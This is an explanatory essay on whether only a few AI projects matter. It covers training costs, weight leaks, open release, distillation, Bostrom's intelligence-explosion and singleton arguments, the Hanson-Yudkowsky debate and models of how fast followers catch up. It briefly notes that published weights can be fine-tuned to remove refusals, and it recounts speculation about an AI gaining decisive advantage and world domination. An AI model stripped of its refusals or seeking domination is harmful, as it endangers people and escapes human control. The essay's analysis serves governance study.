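# The spread of language model capabilities and the assumption that only a few projects matter

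## What is the few-projects assumption?

The few-projects assumption is the view that only a handful of projects will be able to build the most advanced AI, so anyone who wants AI to turn out well can focus on those projects. Much early writing about the risks of AI took something like it for granted. If only a few companies or governments would build the most advanced systems, outsiders could identify them, persuade or regulate them, and hope that the leader would be far enough ahead to spend time on safety.

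Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have cast doubt on this assumption since 2023. One company's model leaked, other companies gave theirs away, and newcomers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the best models within months. Whether these events refute the assumption depends on what it means, and people often treat its several claims as one. Distinguishing those claims requires some knowledge of how developers make these models and what is needed to copy one.

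### Making a model and copying it

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are random before training. The developer runs text through the network and measures how far off its predictions are, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights store what the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming.

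This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. A second stage, post-training, turns the raw predictor into something useful, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. Running the finished model to answer a question also takes chips, though far fewer. People in the field call both the calculation and the chips that do it "compute".

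Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same survey, and failed attempts add a good deal more. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth went on the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other exploratory work. A rival who learns which ideas worked could in principle skip much of that work, but how much rivals really save is harder to say. Of the two smaller Chinese companies in the comparison, MiniMax used about 23% of its research compute for final runs, which is consistent with skipping some exploratory work, while Z.ai used about 12%, hardly more than OpenAI.

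The only project able to build a model may not remain the only one to have it, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) estimated that GPT-3's final training run used about $12 million of compute, or $49 million including the trials and experiments that came before it. Running BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of about the same size, for a day cost about $240 and produced about 150 million words. Anyone who has the file can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

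### Open, closed and unreleased models

Most of the best-known models are closed. The developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through a product such as a chat window, or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests to the developer's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than the more familiar "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that developers who publish their weights often withhold the training data or the full code, so others can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it. An open release also gives up more control than a release of ordinary commercial software, because it has "no undo button". The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once and cut off a customer who abuses the service.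 A developer who has published weights can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

Companies also run new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. In 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist while the public had no access to it. The frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, therefore includes some models that outsiders cannot test. Nearly all published measurements are of the public frontier, meaning the most capable models that anyone can use.

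Lag is the time between the first model reaching some level of ability and a follower reaching it. This gap, which is also the leader's lead, depends heavily on which follower is chosen, as GPT-3 shows. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. By Rethink Priorities' count, it took 23 months before outside researchers could obtain the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B. The shorter lag is for the best-equipped rival, while the longer one is for people who could never have paid for the training themselves. Publication delays also make lag harder to measure. Cottier estimated that DeepMind's paper on Gopher came out nine months later than it could have, and until it did, anyone going by published papers would have overestimated OpenAI's lead.

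### The four claims

The few-projects assumption breaks down into four claims.

1. Few can reach the frontier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Not many organisations can find that kind of money.
2. Others stay usefully far behind. Suppose the leading developer discovers that its new model can break into widely used software. If nobody else will have such a model for two years, there is time to repair the software first. If others will have one in three weeks, there is not.
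3. Outsiders can identify the few and make them act together. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, so a government that wanted to speak to the owners of most AI chips would have had a short list of people to ring.
4. What the few hold back stays held back. OpenAI said in October 2023, in a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that the weights of its most capable models went to nobody but itself and its partner Microsoft. The claim is that a decision of this sort really does keep the model's abilities from everyone else.

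Each of these can fail while the others hold. The most important case at present is the one where few projects can lead but many can follow closely. Budgets like Anthropic's buy a place at the front, but the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The assumption therefore looks sound if judged only by spending, but not if judged only by the lag.

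GPT-3 had already shown a milder version of the same split between who could build a model and who could use one. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after its publication, the only publicly known models of its kind came from companies that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or from partnerships that included such a company. Over the same period, as open releases began, the number of people with the means and skill to run such a model on their own equipment rose to somewhere in the hundreds or thousands.

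In other cases, too, some of the claims hold while others fail. If there are only two projects but they belong to hostile governments, it may be impossible to make them act together. And a single project with a five-year lead would lose it overnight if someone stole its model.

The claim that few projects can reach the frontier is also ambiguous, because the frontier moves. The first model known to have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend and expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. On that projection, many models will have reached the 2025 frontier by 2030, though there may be no more projects at the 2030 frontier than there were at the frontier in 2025.

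Which of the two counts matters depends on the danger. If the danger is a particular ability, such as competent help with making a pathogen, the count has to include everyone who has passed the level at which that ability appears, even if the leaders are far ahead by then. Early strategists such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had in mind something closer to a different danger, that the first sufficiently powerful AI would give its owner control over everyone else. In that case, followers matter only if they are near enough to get there first or to make the leader hurry. People often disagree about whether the assumption has failed because they disagree about which of these dangers is the serious one.

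Policy writing seldom separates the claims. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls the prevailing outlook "Big Compute". In this outlook, the models to worry about are closed, well known, and trained and run on large clusters of chips that a regulator can track. This is close to the few-projects assumption, and it combines the claims about cost, visibility and secrecy. The paper contrasts it with a "proliferation" outlook, in which there are vastly more actors and risky abilities gradually spread outward from the major developers. The two outlooks can both be partly right, since a world with five leaders and several hundred competent followers has features of each.

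### How capabilities spread

Capability diffusion is the spread of AI abilities, or of the weights, data, code and methods behind them, from the first developer to others. It happens by several routes, most of which have names from Cottier's case studies.

- Publication: a developer describes a method in a paper, and others use it.
- Replication: another team trains its own version from scratch to the original design. Cottier counted an attempt as successful if the copy scored within 2% of the original on the same tests.
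- Small improvements on known methods: a team changes a published recipe slightly and gets a model as good or better, without setting out to copy anything. Until May 2022 this was the commonest way to come by a model of GPT-3's class.
- Independent discovery: two teams arrive at the same result separately, often because both have read the same earlier work.
- Leak or theft: someone with legitimate access posts the weights without permission, or an intruder takes them. A thief may want methods as much as weights, and RAND (2026), the American research organisation, has extended its advice on securing weights to cover algorithms.
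- Open release: the developer posts the weights itself.
- Distillation: a follower trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.
- Movement of staff: people change employers and take with them know-how that no paper contains. Several of those who built GPT-3 at OpenAI left to found Anthropic.

A developer has much more power over some of these than over others. It can decline to publish its methods or release its weights. It can also spend money on security. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expresses doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Distillation is harder to prevent because a follower trains on the same outputs that the developer sells. A developer has no defence against independent discovery.

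Just learning that something works helps developers who are trying to catch up. Cottier judged that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the making of GPT-3-like models more than any other factor, including donated compute and free software tools. The claim that what developers hold back stays held back can therefore be true of a model's weights without being true of its abilities. Even if none of a company's files leak, a dozen rivals might offer much the same product a year later.

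### The strategies that leaned on it

Different plans for making AI safe depend on different parts of the assumption. In a lead-based safety plan, the leading project uses its lead to make its AI safe before others catch up, so the plan fails if the safety work takes longer than the lead lasts or if somebody steals the model's weights. Compute governance steers AI development by tracking, limiting or allocating chips and large training runs. It relies on dangerous models needing more chips than most people can gather unnoticed. Agreements among developers to share safety tests or slow down together require every project that could reach the frontier to be known and willing to join. For example, if three companies agree to pause for six months and a fourth company, four months behind them, keeps going, the fourth will take the lead before the pause ends.

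Not all advocates of these plans assumed that the number of projects that matter would stay small. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for governing chips, accepts that capabilities which start with a few well-resourced developers will slowly reach people with less compute, and suggests that controls may delay this spread rather than prevent it. On that view, the assumption needs to hold only for a while, provided that somebody uses the time to prepare. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that no scheme can govern AI as a whole, because the ability to develop it spreads too quickly and reaches smaller actors whose work states will find too hard to monitor. It proposes to govern only the frontier, which still depends on there being few frontier developers.

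## Why did early AI strategists expect only a few projects?

Two separate arguments led people to assume that only a few projects would matter. The older argument was that once an AI could improve itself, its owners would pull so far ahead that other projects would cease to matter. The later argument came after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, when many people concluded that progress came from larger and more expensive training runs, which few organisations could afford.

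### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could then do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the most careful early account of how this would affect competition between projects, and later strategists took much of their vocabulary from it.

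Bostrom starts from a simple relation. The speed at which an AI's intelligence I grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by how hard it is to improve, R, which he calls recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O/R

As long as people do the improving, O, the design effort applied to the AI, changes slowly. An AI that can help with its own design adds its own ability to O, so each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point where the AI starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In one of his illustrations, the AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, and it doubles in ability every 18 months before the crossover. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI becomes a thousand times more capable within about 18 months.

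If a second project follows the same curve six months behind, the leader's AI is about a quarter more capable than the follower's when the leader reaches the crossover. Seventeen months later it is eight times as capable, even though the lag is still six months. This widening depends on the AI getting easier to improve. With a constant R, even if the AI did all the work of improving itself, its capability would grow only exponentially, and the leader would keep the same proportional advantage.

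The leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. Whether any project does depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human to far superhuman ability. To estimate leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The slower superpower was behind by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, even the shorter of these leads would probably let one project finish before the next began. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

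Six cases, all involving heavy hardware and rival governments, are weak evidence about software. Bostrom thought large software projects might be a closer analogy, but he found their lags hard to measure because companies release software in instalments. His best example of an idea kept secret comes from mathematics. British government cryptographers had known about two central ideas in public-key cryptography since the early 1970s, before academics independently discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

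Even if two projects' takeoffs overlapped, there might be only one winner. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year: nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that slower takeoffs could also produce a single winner.

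Bostrom expected imitation to slow the leading project and help the others, but less so once the gap was large. Followers might no longer understand the leader's methods, or might lack the technology to use them. A project run by its own AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe or poach.

The end state could be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. A decisive advantage doesn't guarantee a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike, but the American government instead offered to hand its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused the offer. Bostrom thought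 an AI in the same position would be less likely to hold back, because it might be less averse to risk than a government and, as a single unified agent, would have no fellow conspirators to fear. The prospect of that much power also gives every project a reason to hurry. Bostrom and two colleagues modelled this as a race in 2013.

### The winner might be small

None of this implies that there will be few contenders or that they will be large. Bostrom thought some routes to superintelligence, such as emulating a human brain in a computer, would need big, well-funded projects. He was much less sure about AI that people program directly. It might take a vast research programme, or a small team or even a lone hacker might supply the last idea after decades of published work by others.

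He was similarly cautious about whether governments could monitor AI projects. They might only need to observe the several best-resourced projects to follow the leading one, but they would have to watch a great many people to prevent all unauthorised work, because AI research required "only a personal computer". Researchers leave traces, such as papers, degrees and conference talks, but a project that was secret from the start could pass for an ordinary software company.

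Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, expected the winning project to be small. In a public debate in 2011, he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for his usual scenario, in which a few programmers combine some new insights with published ones and build an AI that can reprogram itself. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him from that debate as saying that "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing". The critic was puzzled that anyone would expect an organisation like MIRI to beat Google or the US Department of Defense.

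Someone who believed that a small team in a basement could build advanced AI could still think that only one project would matter in the end. But nobody could have identified that project in advance, and persuading or regulating a few developers requires knowing who they are.

### Hanson and Christiano: technologies usually spread

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea that one project would get far ahead of the others. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2008 on the blog they shared, and their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects and lead to much faster growth, but Hanson expected that growth across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected it inside one project. According to the book's summary, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless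 to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor to back an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team had a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to show, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

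Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A tool that makes it easier to copy and paste text doesn't help anyone think of the next sentence. If the part that improves accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better raises the total by 2.5%, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If that part accounts for half, the gain is 25%. An AI rewriting its own code would be improving the part that accounts for most of its performance.

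By the end, the dispute had narrowed to what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mainly content, a large amount of knowledge and small components that developers could share, sell or copy from one another. Yudkowsky thought it was mainly architecture, the overall design, and that a few deep insights into it might let one team make great progress. Hanson calculated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and he thought even this was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

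Secrecy mattered more to Yudkowsky's argument for a single winner than he or Hanson suggested, because the argument assumed that whatever a few projects withheld would not spread. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, everyone else would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

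Language models have since turned out slightly different from what either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and pre-training is fairly close to that. But the transformer architecture has been public since Google researchers published it in 2017, and most developers use some version of it. Much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one comes from data and compute, which fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's idea of a small team in a basement.

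The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a similar objection in a reply to Bostrom, which appears in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading group. He argued that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size, and it normally earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world.

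A gain of that size turns $1 billion of work into the equivalent of $10 trillion, when the whole world produced about $80 trillion a year. In the discussion below the post, Christiano added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. One reader objected that a project could overpower those forces, or steal, without outproducing everybody. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

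Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, about forty times Christiano's hypothetical budget if he meant a yearly one. A project of that size would need roughly a 250-fold gain to do $10 trillion worth of work. That is still a huge jump, but larger budgets have made Bostrom's outcome somewhat less far-fetched by Christiano's own reasoning.

Grace also argued that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity without putting anyone in charge, because its developer might sell copies to customers who want different things. She noted that technologies usually end up spread across society this way.

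### From insight to scale

Many of Bostrom's proposals for cooperation rested on the assumption that an AI would be easy to improve once it got going. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed this out in *Superintelligence 28*, a later session of the same reading group. He wrote that a highly secretive international project made less sense if building AI was "a long and incremental slog". Over the next few years, building AI came to look like long, incremental work that was also extremely expensive.

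Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. That year, Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which guided much of the early work in the field. At that stage, an "oligopolistic global market structure" was one of many risks Dafoe listed for researchers to investigate, along with a race that sacrifices safety.

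In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the trend a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. When they increased model size and data in the right proportions, the loss L fell as a power of the training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

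Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, and this held over many orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made very little difference within a wide range. GPT-3 followed a few months later, with almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, and it could do tasks that GPT-2 could not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about how many brilliant ideas a small team would need to build a powerful AI. The scaling laws suggested that a team could get a long way with known ideas if it had enough money, which made a lone hacker look much less likely to win. The need for money also made projects easier for outsiders to find, because a company that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips has to buy them from a manufacturer, house them and power them, while someone who needs only a personal computer can work unseen.

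By 2023 this expectation had become a basis for policy. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of them employees of the leading AI companies, proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models, with registration and possibly licences. They suggested using training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for example, as a simple first test of which models might be dangerous enough to regulate. Such a threshold covers the leading developers and exempts ordinary ones, as long as dangerous models remain expensive to train. The proposal also listed proliferation as a main problem for regulators, since a model is easier to use than to train.

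### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI's founders feared the future that Bostrom had described, with a single winner, and tried to prevent it by deliberately spreading the technology. Their founding announcement, in December 2015, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It encouraged researchers to publish their papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

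People who worried about AI risk disagreed about this remedy from the start. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many feared leaving one company to build general AI and choose its values, while many others feared what people would do with general AI if anyone could download it. She proposed deciding separately whether to share each kind of information. Papers and data seemed fairly safe to share, because a neural network's results are hard to reproduce even with the paper. Releasing all the code needed to run a general AI would be "extremely unsafe", since anybody with enough computing power could then run it and nobody could easily shut it down. In a 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom worried more that sharing might intensify the race.

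OpenAI's leaders had private doubts about openness early on. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He was responding to the worry that, if takeoff was fast, open publication would help somebody unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. This worry already combined an intelligence explosion with an advantage in compute, four years before GPT-3.

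OpenAI shared less of its work as its costs rose. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm, saying it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and in attracting staff. That year it also held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. It offered GPT-3 only through an API. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the data and compute used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that the earlier openness had been a mistake. It is hard to say how far safety concerns rather than commercial interests drove these decisions, because keeping the weights private also gave OpenAI something to sell, which it needed to fund its work.

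### Which claims the two arguments support

The intelligence explosion argument mainly supports the claim that others would stay far enough behind for the lead to be useful, and only after AI has taken over much of the work of improving AI. Before then, the history Bostrom gives allows for leads as short as a month. He also gave some reasons to think a leader could keep its secrets, such as the loyalty of an AI workforce, but these apply mostly once the AI is running the project. The argument hardly supports the claims that few projects can reach the frontier and that outsiders can identify them, since a small project in a basement might be able to reach it.

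Large training runs are expensive, which limits the number of developers, and hard to hide, which makes those developers easier for a government to find. The government would still have to get them to cooperate. Scale gives much less reason to expect a long lead. If progress comes from spending more on known methods, another company with enough money can do the same, and half a dozen companies and several governments have enough. Scale also doesn't help with secrecy, because the trained model is a file that somebody can copy.

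A strategist who accepted both arguments could believe all four claims, and many people seem to have done so without noticing that the claims rested on different arguments. However, neither argument gave much reason to expect the leaders to stay far ahead in the period after training had become very expensive but before AI was doing most of the research.

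## Why does it get cheaper to match a leading model?

A company that repeats an earlier model's training usually pays much less than the first developer did. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to introduce a small mathematical model of how falling costs affect leaders and followers. In that model, followers keep reaching levels that the leader has already passed, but the leader can stay ahead.

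A developer invests i dollars in compute. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the money into a number of arithmetical operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as the loss. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capabilities, the things a model can do in practice, such as writing a working program. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while a capability can appear suddenly.

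Matching a leading model gets cheaper over time because newer chips do more operations for the same money, and better training methods and data improve performance for the same number of operations.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a certain level of performance costs $100 million today. Next year, because f_h and f_a have improved, $100 million will buy a better model. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum, perhaps $20 million, will then buy the original level. This fall in the cost of a given level of performance is the access effect, and it allows more developers to reach that level. The rise in what a fixed budget buys is the performance effect, which helps every developer, including the leader. Researchers can measure progress either way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of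 AI models), examines both the fall in compute needed for a given capability and the rise in capability for a given amount of compute.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor trying to build the best models in the world, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. "Capability X" appears once a model's performance passes some threshold. At first none of them can afford it. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches the threshold first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the same improvements have carried the large investor well past the threshold, perhaps to a new capability that nobody else has.

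A hypothetical example shows how large both effects can be. Suppose the large investor has $1 billion, the company $10 million and the individual $100,000, and each dollar buys 4.5 times as much effective compute every year. (Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date.) If the large investor reaches Capability X today, the company reaches it in about three years and the individual in about six. In those six years, the effective compute that $1 billion buys grows 10,000-fold. Which matters more, the delays or this growth, depends on whether the danger is misuse or domination by one company.

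The order of arrival depends on the capability needing a lot of compute, and some capabilities may not need much. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help with biological weapons.

### How fast the costs are changing

Chips are the easiest part to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar hardly grew until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

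Algorithmic efficiency probably improves faster, but nobody knows how much faster. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or a little under threefold a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate of 60× on the least compute that any model had used to reach a given level.

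This method fits a line through the models that used the least training compute at each capability level, so it can produce absurd results when there are few models to fit. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. Statistical models avoid this problem but need other assumptions, such as the false one that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. There is also very little public data on how much compute goes into post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

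Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public text collections, using one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The experiment was small and left out anything that companies keep private, so the result is probably closer to a lower bound than to an estimate for leading models. Followers get the gain from better public data almost at once, because anyone can download a public text collection.

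Although it is getting cheaper to match last year's best model, it is getting more expensive to match this year's, because leading developers keep spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 times as much money, spent on chips that are 1.49 times as good per dollar, buys about 5.2 times as much compute. Total budgets are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

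### An illustration: how long does a tenfold budget last?

These rates give a rough idea of how long a follower with less money should take to catch up. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's budget, both budgets grow at the same rate, and each developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. When the leader reaches some level, the follower has 1/R of the effective compute it needs. After t years it has gᵗ/R, and it arrives when this equals 1:

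lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

A ratio of ten is realistic for some followers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If each year budgets double, chips improve by half and algorithms improve threefold, then g is 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9, and the lag is ln(10)/ln(9), or about 1.05 years.

The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models is much shorter. With g = 9, it corresponds to a budget ratio of about 2.1. If the real ratio is ten, the remaining factor of nearly five has to come from something other than the follower's own spending and the general rise in efficiency. Faster growth makes that factor smaller, as the table shows.

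| Yearly growth in effective compute | Assumptions | Lag if R = 10 | R for a four-month lag | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Budgets ×2, chips ×1.5, algorithms ×3 | 12.6 months | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 15 | Training compute ×5, algorithms ×3 | 10.2 months | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 50 | Training compute ×5, algorithms ×10 | 7.1 months | 3.7 | 2.7 |

A longer lead is very expensive. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of R, so doubling the lag means squaring R, and the leader needs a hundred times the follower's budget to be 25 months ahead. The lag also depends on how fast the follower's effective compute grows, not the leader's. If the follower's budget stops growing, its effective compute rises only 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gap takes about 18 months to close.

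The gap in budgets may also overstate the gap in the size of final training runs. In Denain and Wu's comparison, OpenAI's final runs used about a tenth of its research compute, while MiniMax's used 23%. If those shares held for a leader and a follower with a tenfold difference in budget, the leader's final run would be only 4.3 times as large, and the lag would fall to eight months. If the follower's share were 12%, like Z.ai's, the lag would hardly fall. The shares come from different companies and years, so this only shows that a follower that can skip many of the leader's experiments gains a good deal.

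Distillation, which lets a follower train on a stronger model's outputs, might account for much of the rest. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it, and expects copying ideas to help less, since large companies copy small ones too. Researchers normally leave out the compute used to train the teacher when they count a distilled model's training compute. The higher estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore already include some of the benefit of distillation, and adding the two savings together could count it twice.

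### When efficiency isn't shared

The calculation gives both developers the same f_h and f_a. In practice, large companies often do better on each. Google designs its own chips and buys them at close to production cost. Going by Epoch AI's prices, it got about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as other buyers got from Nvidia's GB300. Large companies can also pay the best researchers, and they publish less of those researchers' findings than they used to. If the leader's private methods make its compute twice as effective, a tenfold advantage in budget becomes a twentyfold advantage in effective compute, and with g = 9 the lag grows from 12.6 to about 16 months.

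*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much private methods matter, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, came from training compute, from progress that all developers shared, and from the particular developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance. Private methods mattered more among lower-scoring models, where some companies could get a given score from a much smaller model. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

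The result for the best models is less reliable than it looks. It compares Meta's Llama 2, as the best model of the early period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so the best models' compute grows nearly 5,000-fold in under two years. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, it would grow about 25-fold in two years. GPT-4 was already available in the early period and was considerably better than Llama 2, so the starting point was too low and the result probably overstates how much compute contributed. The developer effects also include the use of a stronger "teacher" model, which Mertens and colleagues count as part of a company's "secret sauce", so some of an efficient follower's apparent skill may have come from somebody else's model.

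Their data also end before AI systems were doing much of the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would be of some use to its rivals. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's published figures that the loss of the company's new base models (models that have only been pre-trained) has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A plot of loss against date can't show how much of the faster fall comes from better methods and how much from more compute.

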